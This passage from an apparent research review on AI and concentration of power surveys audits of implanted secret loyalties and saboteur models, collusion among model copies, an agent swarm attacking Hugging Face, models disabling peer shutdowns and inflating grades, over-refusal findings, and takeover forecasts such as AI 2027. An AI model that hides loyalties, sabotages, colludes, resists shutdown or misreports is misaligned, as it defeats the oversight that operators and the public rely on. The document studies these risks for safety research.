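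The dispute partly supports both Cotra's argument and the view that governments can intervene. Segal notes that the US military was using Claude in operations in Iran even as the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk, so the military did depend on Claude. But the government could order Claude's removal, and Anthropic could respond only in court and in public.

The government had this freedom partly because other companies had comparable models. If Claude had been years ahead, removing it would have left the army much weaker than an enemy with a similar model. The process was also slow for a takeoff. The appeals court ruled almost seven months after the designation. If AI had sped up research tenfold, the company would have made nearly six years of progress at the old pace in that time. The designation did not stop Anthropic's research, since the company announced Mythos Preview about a month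 later.

Soon the government wanted access to Mythos too. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had been using it to test the security of computer systems. In June, Defense One (2026) reported, citing a post by The Economist, that the NSA's testers had lost access because their permission came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. By August, other developers had models with similar abilities, according to Defense One (2026), so the NSA had less reason to depend on Anthropic.

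In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance are among the uses that would let a government do without the cooperation of soldiers and citizens. A government strong enough to overrule a company on these uses is better protected against that company, but this may not protect citizens from the government.

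### The NSA and research on breaking codes

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). If only one actor could break widely used encryption, it could read private messages and break into protected systems. This is one way a lead in AI could turn into power over others.

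The companies have not done that. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that Google has made similar progress to a lesser extent. The companies' discoveries don't affect the newer encryption standards that the government wants everyone to adopt. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, and any advantage would shrink as others did the same.

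On 3 December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed. In their statement, the companies don't mention a pause, and they argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

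It is therefore uncertain whether the NSA made the request or whether anyone obeyed it. There is better evidence that the government is actively interested in unreleased models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that in June the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. VandeHei writes that the administration has since rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

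This makes it less likely that a company could build something dangerous without its government noticing. But the government knew about the weaknesses in encryption because the companies told it. A company that wanted to use such a discovery against the state would have kept it secret. Secrecy might not have worked for long here, because another company had found and reported weaknesses of its own.

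## Experiments on models: hidden loyalties and coordination between AI systems

A company that planned to overpower its own state would have to hide the plan from everyone who inspects its models. If it had put a secret loyalty into the army's AI, the plan could fail as soon as an auditor found that loyalty. A misaligned AI would also have to escape notice, and it might need other AIs to cooperate with it. Researchers have begun to test, on a small scale, whether a developer can give a model a loyalty that others fail to find, and whether copies of a model, or related models, act together in ways their operators did not intend.

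### Looking for hidden goals

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue the secret goal of exploiting flaws in how developers score a model's answers. The company then challenged four teams of researchers to find the goal. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI investigator that could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, the investigator found the goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on its first ideas, so Anthropic ran many investigations at once and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The key to finding the goal was searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings, which an outside auditor who can only talk to a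 model cannot do. The success rates may be too high because Anthropic had used this challenge while developing the investigator.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of hidden behaviours by training 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, and training them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model. The best extra tool used a second AI to write many varied prompts, and raised this to 58%. Tools for looking inside the model helped less, unlike in the earlier challenge, so the most useful kind of access seems to depend on how the goal got into the model.

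The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained each version. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51% for the easiest group and 22% for the hardest. Anyone hiding a real loyalty would try to make it hard to find, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to real cases. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger model might succeed more often.

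These experiments resemble misuse more than misalignment, because someone deliberately gave the model its goal. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this kind of training changes only a small part of a model, which may make the implanted goal easier to detect than one that emerges gradually during ordinary training.

Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI auditor held thousands of test conversations with the models. A human researcher, given two hours to study the results, then classified all five models correctly.

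The AI auditor's report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but this evidence disappeared when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The human found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations. As automated research produces more models to audit, companies will be tempted to skip this human review.

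Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so passing this test is a minimum requirement for an audit. The auditor also worked for the company that the models were trying to harm. Internal auditors would be working for the plotters if the company's leaders had ordered a secret loyalty.

### Models loyal to one person

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with loyalty to a particular person. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even if that meant violence or sabotage. They did this in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

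The auditors could only exchange text with the models, and Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew. Auditors who knew only that a model might have a hidden goal or a secret loyalty never found the loyalty with any of five questioning techniques. Knowing what kind of situation activated the loyalty didn't help. When auditors knew which politician the model favoured, between 0% and 17% of attempts exposed the loyalty, depending on the model and the technique.

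These rates are per attempt, so they understate an auditor's chance of success over repeated attempts. Each technique was tried 30 times on each model, so 17% means that five attempts worked. An auditor who suspected the right politician and kept asking would probably have found the loyalty in all three models. Success was much less likely with versions trained on a smaller share of loyal examples, where at most one attempt in 30 worked.

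In a real case, the auditors might be able to guess the name, because an AI-enabled coup has few possible leaders, such as the company's executives and the head of state. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing plausible people and situations one at a time, though they consider a broad search too expensive. Covering ten people and 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 10,000 conversations. A large company could afford that, but the tests would help only if they included the right person and situation.

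Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 random conversations from each training set by how worrying they were. Even when only about 3% of the set promoted the loyalty, one of the three highest-rated conversations did so. One such find is enough to start an investigation. But the monitor needs access to the data, and whoever planted the loyalty may control that access.

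The tested loyalty is also much narrower than the flexible kind a coup would need. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies loyalties by how widely they activate and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do for its master. Lamerton and Roger's models sometimes failed to act on their loyalty even when an AI auditor had full details of what to look for. A broader loyalty would be more useful to a plotter, but it would affect more of the model's behaviour and so give auditors more chances to notice it. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone could hide a broader loyalty.

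A mild case has already occurred outside the laboratory. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a model in public use systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is far from helping someone seize power, but it shows that a model that gives one person's views special weight can reach the public.

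An AI, as well as a person, could plant a hidden loyalty in a model. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists who might tamper with a model's training, and says company insiders and misaligned AI could both do so through direct access to the training data and the computers that process it. If AI does a company's research, strict control over who can change the data protects against both an ambitious executive and an AI trying to pass on its goals.

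### Copies of one model

Some companies now run thousands of copies of a model at once. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, tested whether such copies cooperate when the rules forbid it. They gave a group of copies the same four-question quiz. Each copy had half the answers and could read or write pages on a shared wiki. The instructions forbade sharing answers and didn't mention that the other players were copies of the same model. The wiki had no search function or list of pages, so one copy could read another's answer only if both chose the same page title. The correct answers were random numbers, which no copy could have learned in training.

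The five models studied most closely obtained a missing answer this way an average of 17% of the time with two copies and 56% of the time with 128 copies. Larger groups do better partly because a copy needs only one of the others to have chosen the same title. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B also posted answers more often after reading a page where many others had already posted.

Collusion rates varied widely between models. In groups of 128, Gemma 3 27B colluded in 93% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 13%. More capable models did not collude more. In groups of 16, Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded while the rule was in place, but colluded in 55% of cases when the researchers removed it. The newer Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 almost never colluded even without the rule. Running many copies of a model therefore doesn't necessarily lead to collusion, though Tan and colleagues don't yet know why some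 models collude so much more than others.

Another experiment mixed copies of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B. The two models tended to choose different titles, so copies mostly met copies of the same model. The mixed groups colluded less than the average of the two single-model groups, weighted by each model's share of the mix.

Unlike the sharing of quiz answers, a case at OpenAI was harmful. The company ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, on a difficult hacking test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another through a message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This is much stronger evidence than the quiz that copies can organise themselves against their developer's wishes, although it is a single case and the agents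 were already working on a hacking task.

Experiments with two agents are harder to interpret. *Colosseum* (2026) gave pairs of agents a private channel without telling them to collude. For 58% of the models tested, the pair gained some advantage, compared with 79% when the researchers prompted them to collude. Any gain above zero counted, and a model with no tendency to collude could come out slightly ahead about half the time, so chance may explain many of the unprompted cases. AI judges noticed unprompted collusion in only 11% of the models. The agents may have hidden it well, or there may have been little to notice.

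### Models that protect other models

A company with millions of AI workers would need AI to supervise most of them, and that works only if the supervisors report honestly. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues gave a model a routine task, such as grading another model's work, that would lead to the other model's shutdown if done properly. They never asked the model to protect the other one, but all eight models they tested, from American and Chinese developers, did at least some of the time. The models raised scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other model's weights to another server.

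Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other model's shutdown in 99.7% of trials when company records showed that the two had worked well together. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused the task openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. Open refusal also hinders a shutdown, but at least the operator knows about it.

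Kahn notes that researchers at Google DeepMind had recently offered a less worrying explanation for similar results. They found that models almost stopped scheming to avoid their own shutdown when the instructions no longer stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Dawn Song, who led the new study, told Kahn that her team's instructions contained no such language.

A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the same models and confirmed that they protect other AIs, especially those they have worked well with. The exact rates are less reliable, since Gemini 3 Flash's differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job. Across four models, there was no significant difference in how much they protected the human and the AI.

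This makes it less likely that the models were siding with AI against people. They may have learned a general reluctance to harm a colleague. That would ease fears of an alliance of AIs, but inflated reports would be just as misleading to a company that relies on AI supervisors.

### Traits that pass through training data

Models can also come to share a trait without interacting. In experiments published in 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it produce lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too, although the lists never mentioned them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. It has appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in small versions of Qwen and Gemma, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

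That paper argues that the effect may not be general. LoRA saves compute by fine-tuning a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If the effect depends on LoRA, training a whole model might not pass on traits in this way. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains the GPT results.

If the effect also occurs outside these conditions, it weakens the best defence against secret loyalties, because a monitor that reads the training data would detect nothing wrong. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that similar traits transfer in clusters, so the student may also pick up traits related to the teacher's. Treutlein and colleagues saw a possible example in one of their saboteurs. They had removed the instructions and private reasoning about sabotage from its training data, yet it later stated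 outright that it planned to sabotage Anthropic.

Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student had different base models. A rival that distils the leader's model into its own would then be fairly safe from inheriting a hidden loyalty this way. The risk would be greater inside one company, where many specialised models may share a base model and train on one another's outputs.

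### Whether many users mean distributed control

If a million people use one model for their own purposes, control looks widely dispersed, and the collusion experiments are only weak evidence against this. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the copies had the same task at the same time and a place to leave messages, whereas customers' copies have different tasks and mostly can't reach one another. A company or an army that runs thousands of copies on one project is much closer to the experimental conditions.

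The work on hidden loyalties is a more serious challenge, because copies with the same loyalty wouldn't need to communicate. They could all react to the same public event, such as a declaration of emergency. Until auditors can reliably find hidden loyalties and goals, it seems wrong to count a million users of one model as a million independent centres of control.

Using models from several developers should help more than adding users, since a loyalty planted in one company's model would not automatically reach the others. The results for mixed groups support this, although Tan and colleagues tested only one pair of models in such groups. Using several developers' models would help less if, as Cotra expects, developers trained them in similar ways.

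### Whether models refuse to help seize power

Someone plotting to seize power doesn't need to give a model a secret loyalty if it will help anyone who asks. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 requests to help someone gain undue control over others. Some of the requests would have served a government, for instance by tracking protesters, and others an AI company, by finding its critics or hiding safety problems from inspectors.

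Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But when the purpose was apparent only from the code they had to edit, all five models complied almost every time. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 improved a program that was clearly meant to give worse answers to critics of a company.

Hall points out that the test can't show what the head of an AI company could do by changing the model. The test is therefore better evidence about officials and customers who use the public version than about insiders. AI judges did the scoring, and Hall had not yet compared their scores with human ones.

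Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* describes a later run with 20 models, in which Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none. In a distributed takeoff, someone refused by one model can try another, though it may be less capable. No other model would be nearly as capable in a concentrated takeoff, so the leading developer's rules would matter much more.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, requires it to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that nobody should use OpenAI's models for persecution or mass surveillance. Hall's results suggest that models don't always follow such rules, but auditors can at least test models against rules that are public. If a model helps executives do what its published rules forbid, either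 the training failed or someone changed it.

People disagree about how much models should refuse. Hall notes that a request to speed up content moderation could be ordinary administration or part of a system of repression, and that a private company that trained its model to judge such requests could end up overruling an elected government. A model can also be too obedient to rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models with safety training routinely refuse to help people get round rules, even when an illegitimate authority imposed them. After a successful coup, such a model might refuse to help citizens resist, because resistance would break the new government's rules.

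## Forecasts and scenarios: how likely experts think a single winner is

Estimates of how likely AI is to leave a single winner rely on the judgement of one person or a panel, because no experiment can measure that likelihood. The most direct estimate so far comes from Stefan Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which Forethought published in its newsletter on 16 November. Torges gives about a 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people ends up controlling the future.

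This assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, arrives by the end of the century. It also assumes that developers solve alignment in time, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. A group counts as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it, even if it doesn't govern from day to day. For example, leaders could set the goals of the AI systems that run everything and then step back.

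### How Torges arrived at the number

Torges lists the routes by which a head of government, a company leader or a coalition of them could take control, and gives each route a probability range. The ranges combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. He adds up the midpoints of the ranges to get the total. For example, he gives a 2–10% chance that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI and then takes over the world, so this route contributes 6 percentage points, about a quarter of the total.

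Adding the routes' probabilities is reasonable, since only one group can end up in control. Using the middle of each range is more questionable. If 2–10% means the estimate could be too high or too low by the same factor, the natural middle is about 4.5% (the square root of 2 × 10), not 6%. Torges accepts that the total could be a few percentage points lower. He also thinks less likely routes he left out, such as a takeover by a terrorist group or a single military officer, might raise it to around 25%.

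On almost every route, someone who controls a country still has to gain control of the world. Torges puts the chance that a country achieves a decisive strategic advantage at about 70%, though he is fairly uncertain. If we scale the total in proportion and ignore the one route that doesn't need this step, an estimate of 40% would lower the total to about 13%, and 90% would raise it to about 30%. Davidson and colleagues similarly suggest that the best strategy for someone who wanted to rule the world might be to stage a coup in the leading AI country first.

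Torges's 70% estimate that one country will gain the means to dominate the rest is more relevant to concentrated takeoff than his 23% estimate that a tiny group will end up in permanent control. By his estimates, the first outcome is about three times as likely as the second, so in most cases where one country could dominate, no tiny group would end up in permanent control.

### Why most of the risk involves a head of government

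The autocratic route is one of the two largest. In the other, a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. Torges also includes a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, which earlier work had not covered.

An autocrat already faces few checks, has strong control over the army and could easily take charge of the AI systems that domestic companies develop, but lacks the best AI. Torges lists several ways to get it, including stealing models, sabotaging competitors, trying a different technical approach and directing huge state investment into AI. The countries ahead could respond with tighter security, export controls or cyberattacks. Torges expects autocracies to do better if superintelligence takes longer, because they tend to save more and have fewer regulatory barriers to building industry. This seems right, since a lag of seven months, the average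 for Chinese models since 2023, could be decisive if an intelligence explosion began next year but would matter much less if the race lasted for decades.

A partnership between a democratic leader and an AI company is dangerous because each has what the other needs. The company's AI could make courts, the legislature and elections less effective as checks on the leader, who commands the army that the company lacks.

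Torges puts the total for routes that involve a company leader at only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government could notice its growing power and step in. The wording suggests that the 8% includes partnerships with a head of government, in which case company leaders acting alone account for less.

This figure could be too low if takeoff is fast. If one company's AI became as dominant as Cotra fears, its government might notice the danger and still be unable to do anything about it. Torges's estimate is an average over everything that could happen by 2100, so someone confident that takeoff will be fast and soon should probably give company leaders more than 8%.

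The low figure also doesn't mean one lab is unlikely to outcompete the others. A lab could get far ahead of every rival and then lose control of its AI to the president, who uses it to take over. Torges would count that as a takeover by a head of government, even though the takeoff happened inside one company.

### What the 23% leaves out

Torges assumes that alignment is solved, so his estimate excludes every case in which misaligned AI takes power for itself. It therefore covers only part of the concern about concentrated power that people who fear misuse share with people who fear misalignment.

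Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence arrives, developers have a 60% chance of solving alignment in time, and AI takes over in half of the cases where they don't. The chance that a small group of people takes control of aligned AI is then 0.6 × 23%, or about 14%, and the chance that AI takes over is 0.4 × 50%, or 20%, for a total of about 34%. With a 90% chance of solving alignment, the total would fall to about 26%, but most of it would come from people (about 21%) rather than AI (5%).

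Torges also sets aside worlds in which power becomes concentrated without anyone deliberately seizing it, including the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Some cases are hard to classify. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar imagines a United States that still holds elections, won by whichever candidate offers voters the best material benefits. A handful of oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone believes, but people are getting rich and don't object. Perhaps nobody seized power in this scenario, but the result looks much like the outcome whose probability Torges is trying to estimate.

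### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. This clears up misunderstandings and stops people from deferring to the most famous member. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

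For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they thought it would be over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as before, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

"Power centralization" ranked fourth for average severity, at 3.47 out of 5, but the exact rank means little because the three risks above it all scored 3.49. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nothing changes (95% confidence interval: 12% to 25%). When the whole panel chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

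With precautions, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from power centralization fell to 11%. They expected precautions to help more with competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states, where their estimate fell from about 17% to 7%. One panel member called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because those who develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

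The panel's 18% and Torges's 23% measure very different things, so the first shouldn't be treated as support for the second. The panel's definition covers the concentration of resources as well as power, and mentions unfair distribution and inequality. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on the same scale to something like democracy. A few dominant AI companies that cost everyone else more than $100 billion would therefore meet the definition, even if nobody had taken over a country. The panel also looked only as far as 2030, and nobody asked it to assume that superintelligence would arrive.

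The experts largely agreed that people who use AI are extremely vulnerable to power centralization, but Saeri and colleagues report that they differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe. Power centralization was among the risks with more disagreement, since history offers no base rate for it. An average of 18% could mean that everyone on the panel said 18%, or that four fifths said 5% and one fifth said 70%.

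The average may also be too high. The panelists were AI risk specialists, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The study is good evidence that concern about concentrated power is common among specialists, but it provides little evidence about whether one developer will get far ahead of the others, because the survey didn't include that question.

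METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, concerns an earlier step towards a single winner. If recent trends hold, it notes, AI agents could match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects in under a decade. In some economic models, this could compress many years of progress into months. Even an accurate forecast of such an acceleration wouldn't show who would benefit, since all the leading labs might speed up together. But researchers can check forecasts of this kind within a few years, as METR has begun to do inside Anthropic, whereas a single outcome can't show whether a probability like Torges's 23% was accurate.

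### *AI 2027*

The best-known detailed scenario of a concentrated takeoff is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors start three to nine months behind.

OpenBrain uses its AI mainly to build better AI. In early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. They improve three times as fast by January 2027, four times by March and about fifty times by September, when 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 do the research. The company also keeps its best models to itself for months. In July 2027, its American competitors release systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January. This puts them about six months behind, which by then amounts to several years of progress at the old pace.

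China stays closer because its spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's model in February 2027. By the autumn it is about two months behind. At fifty times the normal pace, two months of work equals about eight years of ordinary progress in algorithms, so even this small lead matters a lot.

Then OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, and the news leaks. China is close behind, and a committee of ten company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story has two endings, and a different side wins the vote six to four in each.

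In the race ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the army and the economy come to depend on it. The American and Chinese AIs then make a deal at the expense of both governments. Cotra gives this as her example of misaligned systems with different goals cooperating. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons, and they alone hold power.

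In the slowdown ending, the committee brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can follow. To protect the American lead, the president gives OpenBrain the other American companies' computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI chips from about 20% to 50%. The company eventually builds an aligned superintelligence that answers to the committee.

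The slowdown ending is better than extinction, and people often call it the happy ending. If nobody could remove the committee, though, its ten members would meet Torges's definition of a small group in control of the future. They would have gained that control through something like an alliance between a government and a leading company, which is one of his two largest routes. Neither ending is a distributed takeoff, since both depend on OpenBrain's lead. In the slowdown ending, the government increases that lead for safety.

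Both endings of *AI 2027* concentrate power, but that isn't evidence that most real futures would. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose which stories to tell, and every extra detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written. A scenario can show whether the steps fit together and which ones the outcome depends on. Readers who doubt the conclusion can then say where they disagree. For instance, they might think that research wouldn't speed up fiftyfold without more chips, or that competitors would copy OpenBrain's methods sooner.

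Since publishing AI 2027, its authors have revised the scenario's dates more than its events. At publication, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but thought it more likely than not to come later. In the new model they released in December 2025, full automation of coding comes about three years later than in their earlier one. In early 2026, they checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been roughly two thirds as fast as predicted.

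Later evidence makes the original schedule look more plausible. In the scenario, AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's algorithms now improve two to three times as fast as before, which is close to that pace, but the estimate compares two recent periods rather than work with and without AI. The scenario matches events less well on who leads. No company has had OpenBrain's clear lead over all its American competitors, at least in the models outsiders can compare.

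In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo still expected AI takeover and human extinction by default, and put the odds of a better future at roughly 25–30%. Forecasters in an earlier tournament, which Saeri and colleagues cite, put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at about 3%. The tournament predates the recent acceleration, but new evidence alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A personal probability shows what one informed person believes and which assumptions matter most to them, but with disagreement this wide, it would be a mistake to adopt anyone's number without examining the reasons for it.

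### Why multiplying guesses can mislead

A common way to estimate the chance of a single winner is to list the steps it would require, guess a probability for each and multiply. One lab would outcompete all others if five conditions held: it leads when research becomes automated, feedback widens its lead, rivals fail to copy it, its AI gives it real power, and nobody stops it. If each has a 50% chance, multiplying gives 0.5^5, or about 3%.

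Multiplying the five probabilities is correct only if the conditions are independent, and they aren't. Suppose there is an even chance of a fast or a slow takeoff. In a fast one, each condition has a 90% chance of holding, and in a slow one, each has a 10% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is half of 0.9^5 plus half of 0.1^5. That is about 30%, roughly ten times the 3% that comes from multiplying the five overall probabilities.

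The way to avoid this is to ask how likely each step is given that all the earlier ones have happened. This is hard because by the fourth condition, one lab has already pulled far ahead and nobody has managed to copy it, yet people tend to estimate as if none of this had happened. Splitting a story into more steps makes the problem worse. Five steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 33%, and ten give 11%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

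Small errors in the estimates also compound. If each of the five steps has a 60% chance, the product is about 8%, but it would be 3% at 50% each and 17% at 70% each. Few people can tell a 50% chance from a 70% chance when they are guessing about an event that has never happened.

Listing many separate routes can instead push an estimate up. People rarely assign less than about 1% to a route they have just described, so ten far-fetched routes can easily add ten percentage points to the total. Torges limits this by leaving out the actors he considers least likely, but his method still depends on accurate guesses about small probabilities.

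Estimates for separate risks are also hard to combine. The Delphi panel gave 18 of its 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. If each of those 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if they were independent (1 − 0.9^18), but only 10% if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues warn against calculating a total from their results, because they didn't ask the panel for one and catastrophes are probably correlated.

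## Policy analysis: one leading developer, several, or many

Torges's 23% depends partly on choices that governments and companies have yet to make, including how many developers build the most capable AI. If two or three companies remain close in capability, each can expose the others' misconduct and use its own AI to check theirs, but none can spend long on safety testing without falling behind. A single developer with a long lead would have time to stop and test, but might not want to. If its AI had a secret loyalty or a bad goal, nobody else would have a system good enough to notice or resist. If almost everyone has capable AI, a hospital can use it to protect its network, but criminals can also use it to break in.

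### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether to merge all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project, which would probably work closely with the US government.

Merging would end the commercial race between Western companies. Forethought thinks this benefit is smaller than it sounds, because regulation could also slow that race and because competition sometimes makes companies safer. Competitors look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible.

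Merging the West's AI companies into one project could either widen or narrow its lead over China. The project would have all the West's chips, so it might pull further ahead and use the extra time to be careful. If its lead grew from four months to nine, for example, it could pause for five months and still be four months ahead. But China might merge its own companies in response, try harder to steal the project's models, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. More bureaucracy and fewer independent teams trying new ideas might also make the project slower than its planners hoped. And a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, however long its lead.

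Whether merging projects would improve security is similarly uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more resources to defend them with, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it could have more weak points than several smaller projects combined, since every extra employee and building adds some. Forethought expects merging to do more to keep models away from terrorists than from China, which has the means for a serious attack and would have a stronger reason to try one.

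Merging would clearly concentrate power, though Forethought isn't sure by how much. No Western competitor would have the expertise to expose the project's misconduct. The project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can work much more closely with one project than with five.

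Good design could reduce these dangers. The project could let many companies adapt and resell its models, and the law could forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But without competitors, the project would not have to sell its products to survive, so it could drop a policy of selling them. Forethought has seen no convincing plan for making the project respect such limits once it had enormous power.

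The paper concludes that the overall effect of merging is very unclear, but that it is probably harmful because it concentrates power. It also argues that how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

Forethought argues that high training costs favour fewer projects but not necessarily just one, in response to people who consider a merger inevitable because these costs keep rising. If training the best model costs $50 billion and customers will pay $120 billion for such models, two companies could split the market and both make a profit.

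### The best case for a single project

Forethought's conclusion depends heavily on how likely AI takeover is. Its researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging projects cuts the chance of AI takeover by a quarter and adds four percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. If the chance of takeover were 8%, merging would reduce it by two points, less than the four it adds to the chance of dictatorship. If the chance were 40%, merging would reduce it by ten points, more than the four it adds. Someone like Kokotajlo, who expects AI takeover by default, could therefore agree with Forethought about the risk from concentrated power and still want one project.

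Forethought also assumed in 2024 that governments could fairly easily regulate the race between Western companies. The US government hasn't done so yet. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes executives and researchers who think their companies can't safely slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered calls for a pause by saying "the Chinese won't pause".

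A single project could pause without getting competitors to agree. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has time to replace its misaligned AI partly because the president has given it the other companies' chips. The case for merging projects is strongest if misalignment is likely, regulation keeps failing, and China has too few chips to catch up during a pause.

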